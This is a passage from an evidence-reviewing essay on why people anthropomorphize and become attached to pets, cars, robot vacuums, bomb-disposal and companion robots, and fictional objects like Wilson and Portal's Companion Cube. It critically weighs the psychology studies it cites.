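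Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues later found that the oxytocin spray also increased gazing in breeds genetically closer to wolves (*Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, 2017). But they had put two strangers in the room, which made the situation more stressful for the dogs. Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) therefore ask whether the oxytocin reflects the pleasure of a bond or a way of coping with stress, which can't be determined from a urine sample.

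Brain scans suggest that a mother's response to her dog partly resembles her response to her child. *Pet Face*, a 2016 review, describes a study in which women looked at photographs of their own child and their own dog. Both increased activity in brain regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation. Only photographs of the child increased activity in some other reward regions that are important in human bonds, while photographs of the dog produced more activity in regions that process faces.

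### How anthropomorphism shaped pets

Serpell argues that people would get little companionship from animals if they didn't anthropomorphize them. A dog that wags its tail at the door is a source of support to someone who thinks it has missed her. A lack of social support is bad for people's health, so he reasons that those who could get support from animals had an evolutionary advantage.

Prato-Previde and colleagues describe a related theory that this began about 40,000 years ago, when people started to credit animals with human thoughts. This helped hunters predict where their prey would go. It also made them feel for the animals' young, and some took the young home and raised them. The theory is plausible but very hard to test, and a hunter can predict where a deer will go without growing fond of it. Serpell's claim about health depends on pets improving health, which is uncertain.

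Serpell also argues that people shape the animals themselves, by feeding, protecting and breeding the ones that seem most human to them. He compares the result to sexual selection, in which peahens' preferences gave peacocks their enormous tails. Dogs can raise their brows, which makes their eyes look larger, and large eyes are one of the features in Lorenz's baby schema. A dog that does this more often may get more food and a better home, and its owner may feel worse about leaving it alone. The argument fits some breeds less well, since shepherds presumably cared more about how a collie handled sheep than about its expression.

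Serpell thinks the traits people like in pets can burden the animals, much as a peacock's tail burdens the peacock. Pet species have done very well in numbers, but individual animals suffer. His example is the English bulldog, whose flat face appeals to people but makes it hard for the dog to breathe. He argues that people would be outraged if a company had created such an animal by genetic engineering.

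Anthropomorphism also causes harm in everyday life. Prato-Previde and colleagues mention owners who overfeed their pets, dress them up or put cosmetics on them. These owners are usually being affectionate and give the dog what they would enjoy themselves, much as they assume it feels the guilt they would feel.

But seeing animals as human can also make people treat them better. In *Mangy mutt or furry friend* (Butterfield, 2012), 57 people rated dogs on either human qualities, such as being a good listener, or canine ones, such as listening to commands. Those who rated the human qualities said they were more willing to adopt a shelter dog and more supportive of animal welfare. Saying so on a questionnaire is much easier than adopting a dog, but the result still suggests that owners need to keep their concern for the animal while learning what it needs.

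### Do pets replace people?

There are two common accounts of why people treat pets as family. In the substitute account, pets stand in for absent people, such as a child who has left home or a husband who has died. In the supplement account, pets add to the relationships people already have.

*Connecting to the Inhuman*, a conference poster by Derksen, Murray and colleagues, offers some support for the first. They examined the shopping records of 784 American households and found that spending on pets rose in the year of a death or divorce and stayed higher the year after. The increase was larger among people who lived alone. Grief is one possible explanation, and another is that some families took in a dead relative's dog. Neuroscience News' *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People* reports that socially isolated people are more likely to anthropomorphize animals. Both findings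 are correlations, and the best-known experiment on the question, in which students rated a pet after watching *Cast Away*, did not replicate.

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, however, cite 2011 research by Allen McConnell and others in which pet owners did better than people without pets on several measures of wellbeing, mainly when the pet met important social needs. McConnell's group also found that support from pets added to support from people rather than competing with it. Walking a dog can also bring its owner into contact with other people.

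Zilcha-Mano and colleagues used their questionnaire to test a version of the substitute account. If pets make up for unhappy relationships, people who are insecure with other people should be more secure with their pets. Instead, among 212 owners, those who were more anxious about people were also more anxious about their pets (a correlation of 0.60). The researchers found the same link in their two later experiments (0.36 and 0.51). Some of this link may come from the questionnaire's wording, since many of the statements about pets were adapted from statements about people.

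The researchers took this as evidence against compensation, but it shows only that pets don't make insecure people secure. Such people may still be using their pets as substitutes. One statement used to measure anxiety is about needing a pet's affection to feel accepted. An owner who strongly agrees seems to be looking to her dog for something she doesn't get from people. Anxious owners also described their bonds as slightly stronger. Prato-Previde and colleagues cite a study in which owners who anthropomorphized their pets more were more anxiously attached to them. The study likewise suggested that pets become substitutes mainly for people who fear abandonment.

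The evidence about people who avoid closeness is too inconsistent to support either account. In the group of 212, people who kept their distance from others were more anxious about their pets, and the researchers suggested that such people show an animal the worries they hide from other people. But this link was close to zero in both later samples (0.03 and 0.04). In one of them, people who avoided closeness with others tended to avoid it with their pets as well.

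The two accounts may also describe the same owner at different times. While both spouses are alive, a couple's dog adds to their marriage. When the husband dies, his widow may start talking to the dog over breakfast because nobody else is there, although neither the dog nor her attachment style has changed. Most studies question owners only once, so they cannot detect this change. The household records cover the same people before and after a death or divorce, but they show only what people bought, not whom they turned to for comfort.

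## Why do people name their cars and mourn their robots?

Dog owners are at least partly right that their dogs have minds. Car owners have much less reason to think this of their cars, yet Brédart's participants gave names to cars more often than to any other possession. A car's front can look like a face, and drivers depend on their cars. Robots also move by themselves, and designers build some of them to need looking after.

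### Faces in car fronts

Sonja Windhager of the University of Vienna and her colleagues showed 40 people pictures of 38 car models and asked about the faces they saw. According to *Life is a highway* (2008), a Florida State University press release, about a third of them saw a human or animal face in at least 90% of the cars. Participants generally took the headlights for eyes, the grille or emblem for a nose and the extra air intakes for a mouth. They also rated each car on 19 traits, and largely agreed on which cars looked dominant and which looked submissive. Angular headlights that suggested a frown made a car look powerful.

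The Conversation reports that the researchers ruled out advertisements and children's films as the source of these associations by repeating the study in rural Ethiopia.

In *Laying Eyes on Headlights*, Windhager, Hutzler and colleagues (2010) tracked the eye movements of 49 people who saw a human face beside a car front and judged, for instance, whether the two had the same nose. When asked about noses, people looked at the grille an average of 2.9 times and at the headlights 2.6 times. When asked about mouths, they looked at the headlights 2.8 times and at the air intake 2.1 times. The researchers conclude that headlights attract attention as eyes do. But the questions led everyone to treat the car as a face, and headlights are large and shiny enough to attract attention anyway. It would help to know where people look during a task that doesn't involve faces, such as guessing the car's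 price.

It is less clear which faces people like. Participants in the first study preferred the mature, masculine and angry-looking cars, but these also tended to be more expensive and prestigious, according to Discover, with a scowling BMW 5 Series at one end and a smiling Toyota Prius near the other. *Isn't It Cute* avoids this problem by comparing car fronts with altered versions of themselves. When the researchers enlarged the headlights and made other changes in line with Lorenz's baby schema, 57 participants responded more positively, as measured by their facial muscle activity and cuteness ratings. People may find a baby-faced car cute and still prefer to own a more aggressive-looking one.

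None of this explains attachment to a particular car. Every car of the same model has the same face, but the man who named his car Josephine presumably felt nothing for the others. A face makes it easier to think of a car as someone, and the next question is whether that changes how an owner treats it.

### Rating a car's personality

Chandler and Schwarz (2010), in *Use does not wear ragged the fabric of friendship*, tested whether people are less willing to replace a car after thinking about its personality. In the first study, 92 students took an online survey about their own cars. One group rated the car on personality scales, such as "quarrelsome" to "sympathetic". A second group rated mechanical qualities, such as "shaky" to "smooth", and a third rated nothing. All the students then described their car in their own words and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to replace it before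 leaving college.

Students who had rated their car's personality gave an average of 2.23, compared with 3.14 for those who had rated its mechanics and 3.15 for those who had rated nothing. In the personality group, 48% described the car as if it were a person, for example by calling it "she" or giving its name, compared with 29% of those who had rated its mechanics and 15% of those who had rated nothing.

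Chandler and Schwarz were more interested in what the students based their decision on. As a measure of the car's quality, they had two coders score how positively each student had described it. Among students who had rated the mechanics, those who described the car less positively were more intent on replacing it (a correlation of −0.50). Among those who had rated its personality, the link was weak and not statistically significant (−0.15). The researchers compare this to friendship, since people don't usually drop a friend for becoming old and cranky.

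The second study, with 127 students, tested whether warmth, a quality that matters in people, would start to matter in cars. Students first found their car's colour on a chart and had to remember its printed name, which was warm for some (such as "summer blue") and cold for others (such as "blizzard blue"). They then followed the first study's procedure. Rating the car's personality again lowered the intention to replace it (2.83, against 3.84 and 3.82 in the other two groups). Among students who rated personality, those given a warm colour name were less willing to replace their car than those given a cold one (2.23 against 3.48). The name made no significant difference in the other two groups.

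The evidence for this idea is thin. Each group in the first study had only about 30 students, and the researchers compared the personality group with each of the others using one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily because they count only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither comparison would be significant (*p* is about 0.08 and 0.06), nor would the effect of warm names in the second study (*p* is about 0.06). The paper also reports the same three standard deviations for both studies, probably because of a copying mistake.

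The measure of quality is also a problem. A student who has just rated her car as sympathetic may write about how much she loves it, while one who has just rated her car's brakes and engine may write about its faults. A coder would learn less from the first description about whether the car works. That alone could weaken the link between the description and the wish to replace the car, even if the first student cares about the brakes as much as anyone.

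No direct replication seems to exist, but Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020), in *Data Replicada #5*, repeated a related experiment about laptops. In the original, with 101 participants, people who imagined two laptops as persons introducing themselves were more likely to choose the one with the better overall score over the one that won on more of the separate features. The effect was moderate (*d* = 0.45, or just under half a standard deviation). Simmons and Nelson ran the experiment twice, with 562 and 584 people, and found effects of 0.09 and 0.10, neither significant. People given the instructions did say the laptops seemed more like persons, but they didn't choose very differently. This is a reason to expect the effect on replacing cars, if it is real, to be smaller than Chandler and Schwarz found.

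Chandler and Schwarz's studies also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the students who took part may have little say in when a car is replaced. Evidence about behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Chandler and Schwarz mention Zipcar, a car-sharing company that named all its vehicles and reported that customers then took more care to keep them clean. The anecdote includes no comparison with unnamed cars over the same period.

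### Trusting a car that talks

A name can make people trust a car without making them fonder of it. The best example is Iris, the self-driving car in the simulator experiment described earlier. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), a study of 100 participants, explains that an experimenter read nearly the same script to riders in the silent, nameless car, so they got the same information as Iris's riders. Iris's advantage therefore can't come from telling people what the car was about to do.

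The researchers combined questionnaire answers with heart rate and visible startle during a staged crash into a single measure of trust. Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher than the nameless car (*d* = 0.48). The difference came mainly from the riders' bodily reactions (0.68). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much trust they reported. Riders blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car, but people who had driven themselves blamed their car least.

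Waytz and colleagues also asked people how much they liked the car, including how much they would want to own one. Participants liked Iris no more than the nameless car. Twelve minutes in a simulator is too short for a bond to form, but the result does separate trust in a car from affection for it, which marketing tends to treat as the same thing. A passenger may relax because a car seems competent, as she would with a good taxi driver, without becoming attached to it.

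It is also uncertain how much of a mind people saw in Iris. To measure this, riders were asked to rate how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A rider could rate a well-engineered car highly on all four without believing it had a mind. These ratings are so close to ratings of competence that it isn't surprising they predicted trust in the car's competence. Epley told Behavioral Scientist, in *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, that a grant from General Motors funded the research and that the company wanted to know whether people would trust such vehicles.

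### Robot vacuum cleaners

A Roomba has no face and beeps instead of speaking, but it moves around the house by itself. Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 owners found through a Roomba forum. Twenty-one had given their Roomba a name or nickname, and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. When the researchers asked who lived in the household, three people listed the robot, with its name and age.

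Owners judged the robot's personality mainly by its movements. Early Roombas steered partly at random to cover the whole floor, and people treated the results as habits. If a robot kept missing one spot or bumping into the same wall, they took it as a sign of the robot's character. One family changed their robot's name from Robocop to Aarnold because they felt the new name suited its personality better. The experiments on unpredictable gadgets would lead us to expect this, although here the stakes were low and the owners were enjoying themselves. Some followed the robot around just to see whether it would avoid the furniture.

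People may grow fond of a Roomba because it needs their help. Its unpredictability explains why it seems to have a character, but a jammed printer is unpredictable too, and people don't grow fond of it. A Roomba gets stuck under chairs and tangled in cables, and most of the owners cleaned its brushes and motors nearly every time they used it, which took about 15 minutes. Twenty-seven of the 30 households had changed their homes for it. One woman threw out a rug because its long pile left the robot "getting frustrated", and another household bought a refrigerator with more space underneath. When Sung and colleagues asked whether picking things up off the floor for the robot was a burden, people said it was a way to show appreciation for its hard work.

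The need for care therefore seems the best explanation of the bond, though the interviews can't show whether the care or the bond came first. Someone who already adores her Roomba will go to more trouble for it. Usefulness probably matters as well, since owners were delighted to have cleaner floors, and so does the time an owner spends around the robot. One man who lived alone felt closer to his Roomba than to his Scooba, a mopping robot from the same company, because the Scooba worked in rooms where he spent less time.

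People also differed in what they were attached to. The owner of Spot minded getting a different unit back from the manufacturer. Another woman bought one of the first Roombas, which broke down often, and kept replacing it. She seems to have been attached to having a Roomba rather than to any particular one. Chandler and Schwarz draw the same distinction when they warn companies that customers who love their own car, rather than the brand, may not buy a new one.

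### Bomb disposal robots

Soldiers who dispose of bombs use robots to inspect and disarm explosives from a distance. The robots are meant to be blown up instead of a person. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013) draws on interviews with 23 people who had done this work for the US military, 22 of them men. "They're expendable", a 26-year-old army sergeant said of the robots. Almost all of those interviewed insisted that a robot is a tool, but many also told stories that didn't quite fit that view.

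One soldier, whom Carpenter calls Brady, named his robot Elly. He coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart, and he described it as almost part of the family. Another soldier said that after a bomb in Iraq destroyed a friend's robot, the team brought the remains back to base. The next day, a sign outside had the friend's name on it and the words "Why did you kill me?" He said losing a robot was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded, but he still described "a sense of loss." In Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*, Carpenter says that soldiers were usually angry first about losing important equipment, and would then add "poor little guy" or mention that they had held a funeral.

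Shared danger is the obvious explanation, and Brady himself said that "a team that's been through a lot is always connected to their robots". But the soldiers' accounts point at least as much to something like James's idea that possessions are part of the self. Unlike a Roomba, whose owner watches to see what it will do next, these robots do very little on their own. An operator steers them by remote control and sees through their cameras. One soldier called his robot "an extension of my hands", and another said he could recognize the operator from the way a robot moved.

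Unpredictability had the opposite effect on soldiers from the one it had on people at home. Soldiers complained of robots that lost their radio connection or suddenly spun in circles. One said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration". A robot vacuum that goes round in circles is funny because little depends on it. Brady did value his robot's quirks, such as its loose controls, but for a practical reason. He had learned them over months and did not want to start again with a new machine.

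The funerals are also hard to interpret. Soldiers joke about terrible things, and a mock funeral for a robot may be partly a way to talk about the person who would otherwise have been in its place. Bomb suits are also exposed to danger and save lives, so it would be useful to know whether anyone has held a funeral for one. In *The Professor of Robot Love*, a conversation with the Center for the Study of the Drone, Carpenter calls the soldiers' emotions "very normal" for people who work closely with a machine every day.

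Attachment could be dangerous if it made a soldier hesitate to risk the robot. The soldiers told Carpenter that it didn't, and Brady said that losing a robot was much better than losing a human being. However, few soldiers would admit to putting a machine before a colleague, and some may not notice that they hesitated briefly. Carpenter is still concerned about this, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Researchers could find out whether soldiers hesitate only by observing them at work or in a realistic exercise.

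### Sympathy for mistreated robots

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of shared history because participants have not met the robot before they see it mistreated. In 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed 41 people videos of someone treating Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, kindly or violently. The violent video made people more physiologically aroused, and they reported feeling worse and pitying the robot. In a second study, the team scanned the brains of 14 people and found a stronger response to violence towards a woman than towards the robot.

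Feeling sorry for a robot does not always change what people do to it. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a Lego robot in place of the human victim. All 20 participants gave the highest electric shock, even though the robot complained of pain. In Milgram's best-known version, 26 of 40 did. Some of Bartneck's participants felt uncomfortable, but people evidently saw a difference between hurting a person and hurting a robot.

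A robot's plea can have some influence on whether people switch it off. In a 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and her colleagues, people talked with the robot NAO and then learned that they could switch it off. The robot begged some of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on. Their reasons included pity, curiosity about what it would do, and worry about making a mistake in someone else's laboratory.

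These results fit the soldiers' accounts quite well. People can feel sorry for a machine and still send it towards a bomb. The results also show that people can feel sympathy without a bond, since nobody in these experiments had owned or looked after the robot. This sympathy is more like the response to cuteness, a quick reaction to something that seems distressed, and it may fade just as quickly unless people have a reason to go on caring.

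### Virtual pets and robot dogs

The Tamagotchi offered people little besides a need for care. The Japanese toymaker Bandai introduced it in 1996 as an egg-shaped toy with a small screen and three buttons. A creature made of a few dots hatches on the screen, beeps when it wants food, play or cleaning, and dies if its owner neglects it. Children took their Tamagotchis to school or asked their parents to look after them, and some grieved when the creature died. The creature can't leave the screen or share anyone's danger, and its demands are fairly regular, so of the machines in this section, it is the strongest evidence that the need for care can create a bond. But the evidence is observational, and the toy's popularity may explain some of the grief. A proper test would give some children a version that never needs anything.

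The robot dog Aibo combines several of these features. It has the shape of a pet, moves by itself and responds to attention. Sony made the first-generation Aibos from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Former Sony engineers at a company called A-Fun took over the repairs, but they had to take parts from Aibos that were beyond repair and had been donated by their owners. Before the engineers dismantled the donated dogs, priests at Kofuku-ji, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo, held funerals for them. By 2018, the temple had held funerals for about 800 Aibos.

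Japanese temples also hold services for broken sewing needles and old dolls, so a service for a robot dog doesn't show that its owner thought it was alive, though some owners may have, in a sense. Such a service can let owners thank a thing for its work and part with it decently. When Batya Friedman and her colleagues studied what Aibo owners wrote in online forums, they found that 60% described it as having mental states, such as intentions or feelings. Only 12% wrote as if it had moral standing, such as deserving respect or being able to be wronged. Most of these owners seem to have enjoyed Aibo's apparent feelings without thinking that they owed it anything.

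Unpredictability and care both help explain this bond, but companionship may explain more of it than either. Aibo doesn't clean the floor, so companionship is its owner's only reason to keep it running. Aibo can also affect people who don't own one. *We Can Do Better!* (Ananto and Young, 2021) reviews studies in which care home residents became less lonely with it. Not everyone wants a robot companion, though. One Roomba owner told Sung and colleagues that he would have liked an Aibo, but his wife refused to have a "fake dog" in the house.

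Aibo's owners could at least keep an old robot going with spare parts. Newer companion robots often depend on their maker's servers, so an intact robot can stop working overnight. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would soon stop talking. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and later released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from a computer at home. A child whose Tamagotchi dies can blame herself and start again with a new one, but Moxie's owners had done nothing wrong and, without that software, could not have kept it talking by taking better care of it.

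## Why do people care about a volleyball in a film or a cube in a game, and do they believe it has a mind?

Moxie talked to the children who owned it, but two of the best-known companion objects in fiction don't speak, move by themselves or respond to anyone. Wilson is a volleyball in *Cast Away* (2000), the film that students watched in one of the loneliness experiments, and the Weighted Companion Cube is a storage box in the video game *Portal* (2007). Many people were sad to lose them, though hardly any can have believed that a volleyball or a box has feelings. This makes the two objects good cases for asking what people do think when they treat a thing as someone.

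### A volleyball called Wilson

In *Cast Away*, Chuck Noland, a FedEx employee played by Tom Hanks, survives a plane crash and spends four years alone on a Pacific island. Parcels from the plane wash ashore, and one contains a volleyball made by the company Wilson. Chuck cuts his hand trying to light a fire and throws the ball in a rage, leaving a bloody handprint on it. Later he turns the print into a face, names the ball Wilson and starts talking to it.

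The screenwriter, William Broyles Jr., gave Chuck most of the reasons people have for loving real objects. Chuck has no other company, and the face makes the ball easy to talk to. He discusses his plans with Wilson and answers objections only he can hear. After one quarrel he throws the ball out of the cave, then panics, searches for it in the dark and apologizes. When Chuck escapes on a raft, Wilson comes loose and drifts away. Chuck swims after it until he has to choose between the ball and the raft, then returns to the raft, sobbing that he is sorry.

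Broyles got the idea while researching the script, when he spent about a week alone on a beach in Mexico and began talking to a volleyball that had washed up. He was already looking for material about isolation, so his experience is weak evidence of what other people would do. Wilson also gave a man alone on an island a reason to say his thoughts aloud.

### A box with hearts on it

In *Portal*, the player controls Chell, who has to solve puzzles in a laboratory run by GLaDOS, a hostile AI. In one test chamber, GLaDOS gives her a box that is identical to the others except for the hearts on its sides. Chell has to carry this Companion Cube through the whole level and use it as a shield, a step and a weight for pressing buttons. GLaDOS then orders her to drop it into an incinerator before she can leave.

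Players' love for the box in Portal was a side effect of the designers' attempt to stop them from leaving it behind. In Portal Wiki's *Portal developer commentary*, a transcript of remarks recorded for the game, Chet Faliszek explains that early testers kept abandoning the box because they thought they had to time a run past flying balls of energy, when they actually needed the box to block the balls. The team's main solution was to have GLaDOS talk about the box a great deal, and testers went from routinely abandoning it to "never wanting it to leave their side".

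Erik Wolpaw, the game's writer, had read in a declassified document on interrogation that isolated people start to become attached to objects. So he wrote dialogue implying that the box was the player's only friend, according to Shacknews' *GDC 08*, a report on a talk he gave with the lead designer, Kim Swift.

The testers' change of behaviour is weak evidence of attachment. Swift described good dialogue as a way to give players hints. A player who keeps hearing that a box is important will carry it around as they would a key, without feeling anything for it.

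Players' behavior at the incinerator is stronger evidence that they cared about the cube. Swift noticed that many would do almost anything to save it, including jumping into the fire. Others jammed the doors open with security cameras to take it with them. The cube had no further use by then, so these players were not just protecting a tool. But some may have enjoyed outwitting the designers, and would have tried to smuggle out anything they were told to burn.

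Wolpaw told Graft (2009), in *Valve's Writers And The Creative Process*, that players originally left the cube behind at the end of the level. The team then realized that players would have to burn parts of GLaDOS in the final battle but had not been taught how incinerators worked. Burning the cube would teach them, and Wolpaw saw that the scene would be "way stronger" if players had to kill it. Killing it also gave them something to avenge. Before the burning, GLaDOS remarks that eight out of ten of the laboratory's engineers think the cube probably can't feel much pain. Few players would have wondered about this until she brought it up. In Gray and colleagues' terms, she is suggesting that the cube has experience, but not that it can plan or act.

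Wolpaw told Sheffield (2008), in *Still Alive*, that the cube did say something at one point, but the team decided it was stronger to hint at speech and keep the cube silent. Swift told GamesRadar+'s *Opening The Orange Box* (2008) that she found it amusing to give an object "a personality that isn't there". The designers did the opposite with the game's gun turrets, which have a cute shape and an innocent voice. The cube suggests that an object can seem like someone without moving or speaking, as long as another character talks about it as if it were someone.

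### Whose attachment is it?

A viewer who cries when Wilson floats away may be crying entirely for Chuck. Chuck has depended on the volleyball for years, while the viewer has known it for perhaps an hour and probably has company. Few viewers would have minded the loss if Chuck hadn't cared. So although the scene is good evidence that people sympathize with Chuck's attachment to the ball, it does little to show that they share it.

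*Portal* is different because its heroine, Chell, never speaks or shows what she feels. Wolpaw described her to Sheffield as a blank slate and a surrogate for the player. Since she shows no grief for the cube, any grief players feel is their own. They have also carried the cube themselves and pressed the button to burn it, which may be why some report guilt as well as sadness.

However, Chell is isolated, while the player may have a flatmate in the next room. What Wolpaw read about interrogation concerns prisoners, so it might explain why Chell would love the cube, but it doesn't explain well why a student with plenty of friends would. In GameSpot's report of the talk, *GDC '08*, isolation is only one reason the cube worked as a character. Another possible reason is that the player looks after the cube for a whole level, as Roomba owners look after their robots. Players can also become fond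 of a companion who mostly looks after them. Marc Laidlaw, who wrote the earlier game *Half-Life*, told Graft that people felt bad when they got its security guard killed. The guard had unlimited ammunition and very little personality, and Laidlaw was struck that people "are getting attached to a cipher".

### Friends on a screen

The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). They were mainly interested in radio and television hosts, who chat to the audience as if each person were in the room. Viewers respond in their heads, learn the host's habits over months of watching and come to feel they know him. Horton and Wohl called this "intimacy at a distance". The host controls the exchange, and a viewer who dislikes it can only switch off. Their most extreme example was *Lonesome Gal*,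 an American radio programme whose anonymous presenter spoke to the listener as a lover would and received marriage proposals from thousands of men.

Later researchers applied the idea to fictional characters. Jonathan Cohen (2004) asked 381 Israeli adults how they would feel if their favourite television character went off the air. People with a stronger bond to the character expected to be more upset, as did people who were anxious about their relationships in general. The second result fits evidence that attachment anxiety is linked to bonds with pets and objects, although Cohen measured predicted feelings, not reactions to an actual loss.

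The theory describes quite well a viewer's fondness for Chuck and a player's relationship with GLaDOS, who talks to the player constantly and never gets an answer. It does not fit Wilson or the cube, because they never address anyone. Everything a viewer knows about Wilson's personality comes from Chuck's half of their conversations.

In *Social surrogacy* (2009), Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg proposed the social surrogate hypothesis, which holds that a favourite television programme can give people some of the sense of belonging they usually get from friends and family. Participants reported turning to favourite programmes when lonely and feeling less lonely while watching. In one experiment, arousing people's need to belong made them spend longer describing a favourite programme, but not one they cared less about. In another, thinking about a favourite programme protected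 people's mood and self-esteem after a reminder of trouble in a close relationship.

A favourite programme is also more fun to think about, so pleasure could explain part of these results. And the hypothesis is about characters people have known for a long time. Most players finish *Portal* in a few hours and have the cube for only one level, so it hardly has time to become a substitute for a friend. Caring for the cube and then being forced to give it up seem better explanations for a bond that forms so quickly.

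### Responding without thinking

Neither theory addresses whether people believe the thing they love has a mind. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people can treat a machine socially without any such belief. A computer that talks or takes turns triggers habits people learned with each other, and they follow these habits without thinking about what they are talking to. If asked, they would say being polite to a computer is silly. Nass and Moon therefore distinguished these responses from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a sincere belief that the machine is like a human. This approach is known as Computers Are Social Actors.

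In one experiment by Nass, Moon and Nancy Green, a computer taught people facts in a recorded voice. People who heard a male voice later said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard a female voice said the reverse. *Talking body* reports that Nass and his colleagues also found that people liked a computer better when it was labelled as their teammate.

The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. People tend to give kinder answers to someone who asks about his own performance than to a third party who asks about it, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. Those who answered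 on the same machine rated it 5.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.5 for those in the next room. Each group had only ten students.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average of 5.7 (*p* = 0.85). The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The new study rules out a difference close to that size, but not a small one.

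This is a serious problem for Nass and Byron Reeves's 1996 claim that everyone responds socially to media "automatically and unconsciously". They reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so thirty years of experience with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar suggests that the original students were polite because a computer that seemed to address them was new to them. They used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing.

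Her experiment doesn't test this explanation, because she did not include a newer machine for comparison. She notes that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But a chatbot in 2003 doesn't seem less novel than a navigation system in 2005, and one could easily sort the studies differently. Stronger support comes from research she cites in which people chatted with a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and believable each time.

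Alternatively, Heyselaar suggests that because people now expect computers to be connected, participants may have assumed that the first machine would see what they typed into the second and been polite to both. Both of her groups gave average ratings similar to those of the students who were being polite in the original study, which fits this explanation well. But Dutch students in 2022 may also have liked the lesson more than American students did in the 1990s.

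*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory in which people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. This revision would explain the failed replication while keeping the idea that people respond without thinking. It would also make the theory harder to test, because almost any behaviour towards a machine could then count as a habit.

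If Heyselaar is right about novelty, politeness to machines fades as people get used to them, but attachment often grows. People keep teddy bears for thirty years and repair old Aibos when they could buy something newer. So even if people respond to new machines without thinking, that can't be the main reason they stay attached to old ones.

### Playing along

The philosopher Kendall Walton offered a different explanation in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). He describes children who decide that tree stumps in a wood are bears, and he calls the stumps props. Under the children's rule, a stump behind a bush is a bear in the game even if nobody has noticed it. The children can run away shrieking without believing there is a bear.

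Walton treats novels and films as props in similar games. In an earlier paper, he imagined a man called Charles watching a horror film in which green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles grips his chair and later says he was terrified, but he doesn't run out or warn the police. Walton concludes that Charles's racing heart and sweaty hands are real, but that it is true only within his game that he fears the slime.

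This account fits Chuck, who has made the volleyball a prop by drawing a face on it and plays with great commitment because he has nobody else to play with. It fits the player of *Portal* even better, since she is playing an actual game. It also explains why people can love a cube with no face or limbs. A stump does not look much like a bear either, but it counts as one in a game where the players follow the rule that stumps are bears.

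The common objection is that make-believe seems voluntary, while a grieving viewer can't simply decide to stop crying. Walton can reply that people often join in make-believe without deciding to, and that vivid imagining has physical effects they can't control. But this reply makes it harder to tell make-believe from sincere feeling. Chuck risks drowning to reach Wilson, which is much more than Charles did in response to the slime.

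### Treating the thing as a depiction

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) builds on Walton to explain how people can chat with a robot that they know is a machine. It compares this to looking at Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor can point at the statue and truthfully say that it is Carrara marble (the raw material), a statue of David (the depiction), or David getting ready to fight Goliath (the character depicted), and she can switch between these descriptions at will.

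They argue that people do the same with robots. In one of their examples, a robot called Smooth offers water to three Danish adults and says "Cheers!" in English. A woman they call Beth lifts her glass and says "Cheers" back to the character the robot plays. A moment later she talks to her friends in Danish about the machine itself, which would be rude if she thought a person was standing there.

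On this account, film viewers imagine that they are in the scene as invisible observers, while people with a puppet or a robot imagine that the character is in the room with them. In *Cast Away*, viewers imagine being on the island, where Chuck imagines that Wilson is with him. This may be why viewers don't talk to Wilson themselves.

Clark and Fischer's best evidence against automatic responses is that many people do not interact socially with robots. When robots greeted people, 97% returned the greeting in one laboratory study, 78% did so in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and only 40% replied to a talking wheelchair. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and the rest went straight to their question. An automatic response should vary less than this, although the robots and settings also differed greatly.

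In a study by Peter Kahn and his colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer think the participants meant the character when they talked about feelings and the machine when they talked about selling. But the participants may have seen Robovie as a single thing that has feelings and can be sold, like a dog. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not say yes or no, and one participant called it "half living, half not".

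Some critics argue that people see robots as a category of their own. Others argue that people treat robots as real agents once they are dealing with one, or that ordinary anthropomorphism explains the same behaviour without a special theory of depictions. Carroll (2023) objects that robots blur the line between character and prop. This seems right, since a robot's machinery, unlike a statue's marble, physically hands over the water. Clark and Fischer accept that a depicted character can do real things, such as kick a real ball. That keeps their theory consistent, but a character who does enough real things is hard to distinguish from an agent.

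The theory works less well for objects that were not designed to look like anyone. Chuck's ball depicts a face, but a plain box with hearts on it, a Roomba or a car called Josephine has no part that corresponds to an eye or a hand. Clark and Fischer wrote about social robots and did not claim to explain these cases. Walton's stumps are a better model for them.

### A gut response against one's beliefs

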